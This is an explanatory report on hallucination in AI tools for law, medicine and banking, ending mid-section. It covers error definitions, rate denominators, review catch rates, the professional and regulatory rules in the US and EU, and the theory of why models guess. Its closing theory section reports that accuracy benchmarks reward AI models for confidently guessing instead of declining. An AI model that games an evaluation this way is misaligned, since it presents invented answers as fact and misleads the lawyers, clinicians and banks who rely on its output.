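# Hallucination risk in AI tools for law, medicine and banking

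## What counts as a hallucination, and what "near zero" measures

A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it cites. Hallucinations matter most where people act on what the system writes. Lawyers use AI assistants to research case law and draft briefs, and doctors use them to write up consultations. American brokerage firms use them mainly to summarise documents and extract facts, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees those firms. A lawyer is personally responsible for filing an invented case, and a bank is responsible for misquoting a rule, so both want far fewer false statements than a casual user would accept.

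In February 2024 an executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that the company's search-based method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of legal research tools from Thomson Reuters and its rival LexisNexis, found such claims overstated. Whether such a claim means anything depends first on which errors one counts and what one divides the count by.

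### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. To answer a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against a court register or a patient's chart. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), treats false output as a natural result of this design, since predicting the next word can produce either accurate or inaccurate text, and as a particular problem in long answers and in fields that demand expertise.

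A model's false sentences read like its true ones because the same process produces both. A legal citation has a fixed form, with party names, a volume, a page and a year, and a model that has processed thousands of them can fill in that form for a case no court heard. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each wrong answer had the same format as a correct one, whereas a person who is bluffing will often give a vague answer.

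According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on the legal consequences of AI mistakes, lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said that they had not known the software could invent things, or that they had taken it for something like Westlaw. A language model on its own will usually return text even when a database would find no matching record and return nothing.

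Those lawyers were mostly using general-purpose models, which are language models or chatbots sold for any use, without a profession's sources or checks. A vertical tool is an AI product that combines a language model with sources, checks and a workflow for one profession. Examples include Westlaw's research assistant and ambient scribes, which listen to medical visits and draft the clinical notes. Many vertical tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a document collection and the model answers from the results. In *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, Johnston contrasts this with a model's "parametric memory", the patterns that training leaves in its internal numbers. A model cannot reliably cite a source from those patterns.

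### Fabricated, misgrounded and missing

A fabricated source is a case, quotation, study or record entry that does not exist. *Hallucination-Free?* reproduces an answer in which Westlaw's tool relied on a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In medicine, the fabrication can be a single line. Wael Salloum, a cofounder of the clinical AI firm Mendel, told the medical news site MDedge about summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. In banking, a credit memo might quote a covenant that is not in the loan agreement.

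A misgrounded statement cites a real source that does not support it. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the constitutional right to same-sex marriage. The conclusion was correct when the paper appeared and the case is real, but the case does not support the conclusion. Similarly, a doctor might get a recommended dose for a child that cites a trial of adults only, and a compliance officer might get a reporting deadline that cites a rule with no deadline in it.

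An omission leaves out something the reader needed, such as the later decision that overturned a precedent, the chest pain a patient mentioned in passing, or a missed payment in a borrower's file. It is not a hallucination under the definition used here, because the tool has stated nothing false. But it can do just as much harm, and it leaves no sentence for a reviewer to check.

People who measure or sell these tools do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. That promise holds, at best, in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the company's tool returned a real opinion by a different judge. If only the links have to be real, that answer contains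 no hallucination, and the paper points out that a tool could meet the same standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

Definitions in medicine and finance vary too. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) calls medical "hallucination" an umbrella term and divides it into seven kinds of error, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions, which many engineers would classify separately. FINRA defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information presented as fact, and says misread regulations and wrong client or market data could distort a firm's decisions. Two vendors' hallucination rates may not be comparable if the vendors define the term differently.

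### A rate needs a denominator

Even with a settled definition, a hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarising, finds published rates between 1.47% and 61.6%. The studies differ in the units they count, as well as in their tools and tasks.

The 1.47% figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, all employees of the scribe company Tortus AI. They had doctors compare clinical notes with the transcripts of mock consultations, sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 contained something that the transcript did not support. The same result sounds much worse when expressed as an average of 0.42 unsupported sentences per note.

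A doctor signs whole notes, so the useful question is how often a note contains at least one error. Take a rate of 1.5% per sentence and a note of 25 sentences. Each sentence is clean with probability 0.985. If errors strike independently, all 25 are clean with probability 0.985^25, or about 0.69, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.985^25 ≈ 0.31.

Almost a third of the notes would need a correction if errors were independent, which is a strong assumption. If no note had more than one error, 37.5% of notes would be affected (25 × 1.5%). If errors clump, fewer notes are affected, but those notes contain several errors. Asgari and colleagues saw clumping across their eighteen experiments, where one way of prompting the model produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes and another produced 3.

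The denominator can also distort a comparison within a single study. The same doctors found 1,712 transcript sentences wrongly left out of the notes and 191 hallucinations, a ratio of about nine to one. The percentages, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, make omissions look only a little more than twice as common. This is because the omission rate is a share of 49,590 transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, which are much shorter than the transcripts.

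The hallucination rate on a question-and-answer test depends on what the wrong answers are divided by. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 70 correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15. Its "hallucination rate" on this test is 15 out of 30, or 50%. It would be equally correct to say that the model gave a false answer to 15% of the questions, or that 18% of the answers it gave were false. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate fell from 92% for one OpenAI model to 51% for its successor. The second figure means that the newer model gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it did not get right, not that half of its answers were false.

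*Hallucination-Free?* scores each answer as a whole, so one bad citation among ten makes the entire answer count as hallucinated, whereas counting by citation would give an error rate of 10%. The version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs is stricter. It gives a piece of legal work no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, however good the rest is, which is closer to how a judge would treat a brief.

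### What gets past the checks

None of these rates yet describes what a client or patient experiences, because somebody usually checks the work first. Suppose an organisation produces N documents with a tool, a share p of them contain a serious error (one each, for simplicity), and reviewers or automatic checks find a share d of those errors before anyone relies on the work. Then

residual errors = N × p × (1 − d).

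The catch rate, d, is the share of errors that checks catch. A residual error is one that survives every check and reaches a client, patient, court or customer. In a hypothetical example, a firm produces 10,000 documents, and 2% of them, or 200, are seriously wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of those, the other 20 go out.

A count of 20 errors doesn't measure how serious they are. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are, so each class of error needs its own p and d, and a cost to multiply by. Suppose each of the 20 errors costs $50,000 to put right, for a total of $1 million. Suppose also that 1,000 of the documents contain a trivial error costing $100, and that reviewers miss half of these errors. The 500 that remain cost $50,000 in total. They outnumber the serious errors 25 to 1 but account for only about a twentieth of the combined cost.

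Asgari and colleagues similarly marked an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They stress that 44% of hallucinations were major, against 17% of omissions. But omissions were much more common, so there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Tracking only hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors.

### Why costly errors push the target toward zero

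The more harmful an error is, the fewer an organisation can accept. If the firm above will accept one serious residual error in 10,000 documents and its reviewers still catch 90%, then p must fall from 2% to 0.1%. For documents of 25 sentences, that is roughly one serious error in 25,000 sentences. Such a strict limit is reasonable in criminal defence, where a client may lose their liberty. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), which grew out of work with a public defenders' office in New Jersey, calls the failure rates of generative models unacceptable because an invented citation or a misstated precedent can affect how a case ends.

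The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. If the catch rate, d, falls from 90% to 80%, residual errors double, just as they would if the tool made twice as many errors. Plausible errors lower d because they are harder to check. A reviewer can expose an invented case with one database search, but exposing a misgrounded statement requires opening the source, reading it, judging its authority and comparing it with the claim. For this reason, *Hallucination-Free?* describes misgrounded statements as potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

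NIST warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and expects it to grow as systems become more reliable. In the worked example, if an improved tool halved the error rate to 1% but its users checked less carefully and caught only 80% of the errors, the firm would still send out 20 bad documents.

Professionals also make mistakes without software. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors' notes averaged one error and four omissions each. In their own small comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. A company that sells scribes has an interest in that result, but the right comparison is still between a professional with the tool and the same professional without it.

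The objection is weaker when faults repeat. A doctor's slip usually affects one chart, but a tool that misreads a lending rule may repeat the error in every file the rule applies to, and at every bank that uses the same underlying model. NIST describes shared models as possible "single points of failure". Suppose the 200 bad documents in the earlier example all contain the same misreading, and reviewers have a 90% chance of noticing it and correcting all 200. The expected number of residual errors is still 20, but there is now a one-in-ten chance that all 200 go out, a risk that can't be seen from the average.

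Checking also costs money, and when tolerance for error is low, that cost can outweigh the tool's savings. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI drafts because failing to check costs them more than checking does. The invented figures are consistent with this. At a 2% error rate and $50,000 an error, an unchecked document carries an expected loss of $1,000. A $250 check that catches 90% of errors brings the total to $350, including the expected loss from errors it misses. But if the tool saved only $300 of drafting time, the firm is $50 worse off than if it had never bought it. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, the expected loss without checking would be $100, so on cost alone the firm would do best to stop checking and keep $200 of the saving.

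*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that lawyers' duties of honesty and of candour to the court oblige them to verify whatever an AI tool produces, so any gain in efficiency brings a matching increase in checking and the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), written for general readers. A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that he offers no new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI for particular parts of a file, whatever its failings in legal research. The reply seems right about that, but it doesn't show that the gains survive checking either. A lawyer can check a date in a chronology against its source letter in seconds, but confirming that a forty-page judgment supports an argument requires reading the judgment,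 which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

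## What professional rules and regulators require

The main American and European rules for lawyers, clinicians and banks make a person or institution responsible for the finished work and describe, usually in general terms, how much care they must take. None of these rules sets a maximum hallucination rate, such as an acceptable share of wrong sentences in a credit memo.

The rules require near-zero error only indirectly, and only for invented sources. Most of them excuse a mistake that slips past reasonable care. A fabricated source seldom does, because one search exposes it, so a professional who passes one on has very little defence. The rules allow more latitude for misgrounded statements that cite real sources, because two competent lawyers may honestly disagree about whether a judgment supports an argument, and two doctors about whether a trial applies to a patient.

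### Lawyers

Each American state sets binding conduct rules for its lawyers, mostly by adapting the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. An official comment extends this to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology, so lawyers can't easily plead ignorance of the technology, as some did in the early sanctions cases.

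Model Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law, or to leave an earlier false statement uncorrected if it was material. A lawyer who files an invented case believing it is real has not knowingly made a false statement. The duty to correct starts when the lawyer learns the truth, for instance when opposing counsel writes that nobody can find the case. A lawyer who keeps defending the citation after that has a candour problem as well as a competence problem.

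Model Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Partners must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that this help meets the lawyers' professional standards. The rule was written with human helpers in mind, but it fits software fairly well. A firm cannot discipline a language model, so the duty falls entirely on whoever chose it and whoever supervises its use.

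In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each pleading and motion. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If the inquiry was inadequate, the court can sanction the lawyer and must ordinarily hold the law firm jointly responsible.

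In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that a reasonable inquiry requires a lawyer, at the very least, to read the authorities cited and so confirm that they exist and are valid. Reading a case will often also reveal that it does not support the argument, so the test is more demanding than it first appears. Courts have since sanctioned many lawyers over AI errors, including in *United States v. Farris*.

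In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Such opinions are advisory, though state regulators pay attention to them. The committee said the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less verification, particularly where a lawyer's past experience gives good grounds for trusting it. The committee was stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority.

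One example in the opinion comes close to letting lawyers test an AI tool on a sample instead of checking all of its work. A lawyer uses the tool to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested it on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate, the committee would not necessarily expect a manual review of the rest.

The committee gave no sample size, and the size matters a great deal. Suppose the lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors. A tool that gets 5.8% of summaries wrong would pass this check one time in twenty (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 6%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the level that the firm in the earlier worked example needed, the lawyer would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no errors (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), and few deals involve that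 many contracts. The committee's example makes sense where a wrong summary would do little harm, or where someone will read the important contracts anyway, but a test of ordinary size cannot show that a tool is nearly free of errors.

The opinion also affects who pays for checking. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent prompting the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Yuvaraj's paradox is therefore less of a problem for a firm on hourly fees, because the client receives the saving but also pays for all the checking.

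Some judges have wanted a more explicit requirement than Rule 11. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in a filing or that a human had checked the AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional databases. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed requiring a similar certificate but dropped the idea in 2024. It reminded lawyers that existing rules obliged them to check their filings, and that using AI would not excuse a breach.

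Florida adopted an explicit requirement in 2026 to verify that cited authorities exist. Critics rightly note that such rules duplicate older duties, since no competent lawyer was ever free to cite cases without looking them up. But a careless lawyer can argue about what "reasonable inquiry" means, and has almost no room to argue about a duty to confirm that a case exists. Checking only for existence would still miss errors like the answer, described earlier, that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* for the right to same-sex marriage. The lawyer who filed it would have to answer under the broader duties.

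### Clinicians

American medicine has no equivalent of Rule 11 for patient charts, but a signature has a similar effect. Federal rules for hospitals that take Medicare patients require the person responsible for a service to authenticate its record entry. When a doctor signs a note drafted by an ambient scribe, any symptom the scribe invented becomes part of the doctor's own account of the visit. An invented detail in a signed order also becomes the doctor's own, with quicker consequences because a nurse or pharmacist may act on the order within minutes.

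Liability for harm comes mainly from state malpractice law. A patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and that this caused an injury. The clinician still has this duty when an AI tool contributes to the error. In 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, likewise held physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for harm that results.

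Doctors are as personally responsible in law for their notes as lawyers are for their briefs, but a false note is probably much less likely to be discovered than a false citation. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up each case in a brief. Nobody has a similar reason to audit a routine clinic note, so a false line may go unread until another doctor relies on it years later. Malpractice law punishes only errors that harm someone and that someone traces, which makes it a weaker check on false notes than court procedure is on false citations.

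Medical device law applies to the software, not the doctor. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient data and clinical guidelines, and must give its recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

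The FDA's current guidance on these conditions dates from January 2026. For independent review, the agency recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. The FDA previously treated software that offers a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. It remains wary of software used for time-critical decisions, because a clinician in an emergency may not have time to examine the reasoning.

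This gives developers a commercial reason to show sources, since a tool that reveals its basis may avoid device review. But the software can meet this condition even if clinicians never check the sources. In the earlier example of a child's dose that cites a trial of adults only, a link to the trial would let the doctor find the mismatch in a minute or two, but it wouldn't protect a busy doctor who trusted the link without opening it.

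Ambient scribes mostly fall outside this debate. A tool that only writes up what people said in the room makes no recommendations, and developers generally market scribes as documentation software that needs no FDA clearance. So usually no regulator tests a scribe's accuracy before a hospital buys it.

California has written clinician review into law. AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout an online chat, and comes at both the start and the end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

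A message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed is also exempt from the notice requirement. The law treats human review as a substitute for telling the patient, but it does not specify how long the review should take or how many errors the reviewer should find. A doctor who approves forty replies in ten minutes can omit the notice just like one who compares each reply with the chart, but may catch far fewer errors. The first doctor's patients lose the warning and may get little protection in return.

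### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems more directly than any of the American rules above, but only those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

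The EU AI Act covers the three professions unevenly. Its high-risk category includes software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, many AI medical devices, and tools that help judges research and interpret the law. It does not include fraud detection software or the AI research tools law firms use, even though those research tools may produce the same false citations as a judge's. The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses, including credit scoring. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to postpone the obligations for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

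Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a numerical requirement. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. But the provider largely chooses the metric. The maker of an AI medical scribe, for example, could declare its error rate per sentence, which is lower than its error rate per note. The Act directs the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks, and without them the declared figures will be hard to compare.

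European law is also moving some of the cost of errors onto vendors. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Its maker may have to compensate people injured by a defect, even if they do not prove negligence. This might help a patient harmed by a faulty clinical tool, but it would not help a client who loses a lawsuit or a bank that misprices a loan, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

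### Bank models before and after April 2026

Bank supervisors deal mainly with the institution. An analyst who signs a faulty credit memo may lose their job, but an examiner wants to know whether the bank had controls that should have caught the mistake.

For fifteen years, the main American guidance on model risk management was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and review each one at least once a year. Validation included checking that the design was sound, monitoring the model as conditions changed, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The same expectations applied to models bought from vendors. SR 11-7 set no error limit, so each bank decided how much inaccuracy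 it could accept in a given model and had to be able to defend that decision.

Comparing outputs with later events works well for a credit-scoring model. If the model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default, the bank can expect about 200 defaults and compare that with the actual number. A language model that summarises a loan agreement makes no forecast to check. To score it, somebody has to read the agreement and compare it with the summary, then repeat this for every document in the sample. The bank can adapt the procedures to text, but it has to produce the correct answers itself.

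The agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, retains validation, monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent and senior enough to force changes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, introduced the same guidance to national banks and withdrew the 2011 text and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance is looser. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

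The new guidance covers neither generative AI nor agentic AI, which takes actions such as initiating a payment as well as producing text. The agencies explain in a footnote that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Even without the footnote, the guidance would not have suited a drafting assistant well. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and a summary of a covenant is not a quantitative estimate. The exclusion matters more for hybrid uses, such as a language model that reads a loan application and returns a risk score. That score is a quantitative estimate, so without the footnote the tool would seem to fall under the guidance.

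Under the same footnote, banks' existing risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool the guidance leaves out. So a bank must still decide how to test a generative tool, but with less help from its supervisors. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask publicly for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### What examiners now look at

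The OCC gave its own examiners something more specific on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The bulletin is about ordinary AI, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An executive order of September 2026 made "super intelligence" the US administration's name for everything federal law had called artificial intelligence, along with what the OCC, citing the order, calls the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies. The term therefore covers both a bank's chatbot and its fraud filter.

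In the framework attached to the bulletin, the OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from failure or misuse grows. Examiners may look at what a mistake would do, how much authority the bank has given the software, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

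The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors for classifying a use, which include the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers and on the bank's finances, the software's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and how well anyone can explain the output. By these factors, a tool that summarises public news for traders would rank low, while one that rejects mortgage applications without human review would rank high. None of the factors is an error rate, so a tool's tier depends on the job it does, not on how often it is wrong.

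The OCC's drafting example could mislead a bank about hallucinations. A model that drafts internal credit memos cannot approve a loan, but if it misquotes a covenant and the credit committee approves the loan relying on the memo, the harm is the same as if the model had approved it. A bank that classifies the tool by its permissions alone will put it in too low a tier. Consequence is one of the listed factors, and the bank has to consider the decisions people make based on the draft.

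Morrison Foerster, a law firm, distinguishes two forms of human oversight. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means someone reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while "human-on-the-loop" means someone watches the system at work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A reviewer can stop a false statement before it reaches a customer, but a monitor may notice it only after several customers have received it, so a bank that relies on monitoring also needs a way to find and correct those messages.

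Counting oversight as a reason for a lower risk class can lead a bank to underestimate a tool's risk. If a bank ranks a tool as moderate because an employee must approve every output, and the employee approves nearly everything, the ranking assumes that the employee is catching errors when they are not. The framework allows for testing, and for monitoring that covers rare but serious failures as well as average performance. As part of that monitoring, a bank could plant known errors in a sample of drafts and count how many its reviewers find, but the framework does not require it to.

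Regulators pay less attention to errors that could affect several models or uses at once. For traditional models, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies consider it sound practice to assess risk in aggregate, including anything that could make several models fail together. In its framework for generative AI, the OCC states that banks need not add up such risk across the bank, even though a bank may use one language model for its credit memos, compliance answers and customer letters. The OCC lists concentrations only as something a bank may include in its internal reports.

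The OCC says none of this is binding. Its examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will take. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency also does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because compliance officers who know what examiners may ask about have a reason to prepare answers. Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even when it lacks the force of a rule.

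The OCC prepared the framework with AI assistance, and, according to a footnote, a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI Supervisory Framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. That figure is a share of institutions, not of money, and many of the largest banks have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. The state framework also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as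 Federal Gap Persists* (2026), whereas the federal agencies left those systems out in April.

### Brokerage firms

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep its business within securities law. Rule 2210 forbids false or misleading communications with the public and requires a qualified principal, a senior registered employee, to approve retail communications before use. Neither rule is about AI, but both apply whether a person or a program wrote the text.

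How much checking an AI text needs can depend on how many people receive it. Rule 2210 defines a retail communication as one sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. An AI-drafted newsletter to a thousand clients therefore needs a principal's approval before it goes out. A written answer to a single client generally counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise and review but need not approve in advance. The correspondence category was written with letters from individual brokers in mind. A chatbot can send thousands of individual answers a day, all with the same mistake, and each may still look like correspondence.

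FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests how firms might apply these duties to generative AI. Firms should consider testing a tool's reliability and accuracy before they deploy it, and monitoring its prompts and outputs afterwards. FINRA also suggests keeping logs, recording which version of a model was in use at a given time, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. The version record is useful because vendors update models often, and a firm that finds a misquoted rule needs to know which other documents came from the same version. All of this is guidance on existing obligations, and FINRA gives no acceptable error rate.

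### Flexibility, or a gap for banks to fill

People who follow bank regulation disagree about the loose federal approach. Some think it suits a technology that changes every few months. A detailed testing standard written in 2024 would have described systems that banks have since replaced. It might also have required the same validation for a meeting summary as for a lending decision, and a bank that has to spend months validating a summariser will often do without it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

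Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also thinks supervisors can manage without new rules. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The law partly supports him. Supervisors can act against an unsafe practice whatever technology is behind it, so they do not need a rule about hallucinations to object to a bank that sends its customers false statements.

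Others see the same documents as an abdication. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, observes that federal banking agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts the regulators' explanation that the pace of change makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks must still face the risks. Both wrote before the OCC's November framework, which addresses part of the complaint by giving examiners at national banks a structured list of topics to ask about, including agentic systems. The framework does not specify what answers would be satisfactory.

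Banks that want more detail can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Treasury Department issued it in February 2026 along with an AI lexicon, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, 2026). More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, which contains 230 control objectives on subjects from data and validation to vendors and consumer protection. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler presents it as a blueprint that should stand up to audit, and expects state regulators to look to such documents for emerging best practice. The firm advises banks on compliance, so it has some interest in that forecast, but the state framework that followed in September makes the forecast look reasonable.

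For hallucinations, the flexible reading seems right that existing rules settle who is responsible, since everyone involved accepts that a bank must answer for a false statement in a customer letter. But the gap reading seems right about evidence. Banks have no indication of how many drafts to test, what error rate is too high for a given use, or how to show that their reviewers catch mistakes. A large bank can pay a validation team to work that out, while a community bank with a handful of compliance staff will more likely depend on its vendor's figures. Doing even that properly would have been hard for an ordinary statistical model under the April guidance, since the agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold the code, data and methods behind their products.

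## Theory: why models guess, and what declining to answer buys

A vendor can lower a tool's error rate by making its answers more accurate, or by having it decline questions it would probably get wrong. A language model does not learn to decline well on its own. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, give two reasons in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper with the birthday experiment. They argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

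### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a large body of text to produce a base model. Kalai and colleagues relate a base model's errors to the easier task of labelling statements as valid or invalid. A model that wrote only valid statements would have to distinguish them from invalid ones, so whatever makes labelling hard should also cause errors in writing.

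To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Assume the training text contains no errors at all. Now build a labelling test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are random errors. The language model serves as the labeller: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If M is the share of test items it labels wrongly, and err is the probability that the model writes an error, then

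err ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ.

In words, a base model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when labeling statements, minus two corrections. The first, the ratio |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

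The factor of two comes from how the test is built. A false statement that passes makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid statements that fail also lead to errors, though less directly. A calibrated model gives failing statements about as much total probability as the training source does. The valid ones among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so the rest goes to false statements.

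A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model mislabels 10% of the test, it must give a false date at least 19.5% minus δ of the time.

The inequality holds for any model, but it is informative only when δ and the ratio are small. It assumes clean training text and, for question answering, training questions that resemble the ones users ask. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where those assumptions fail.

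### Facts that appear only once

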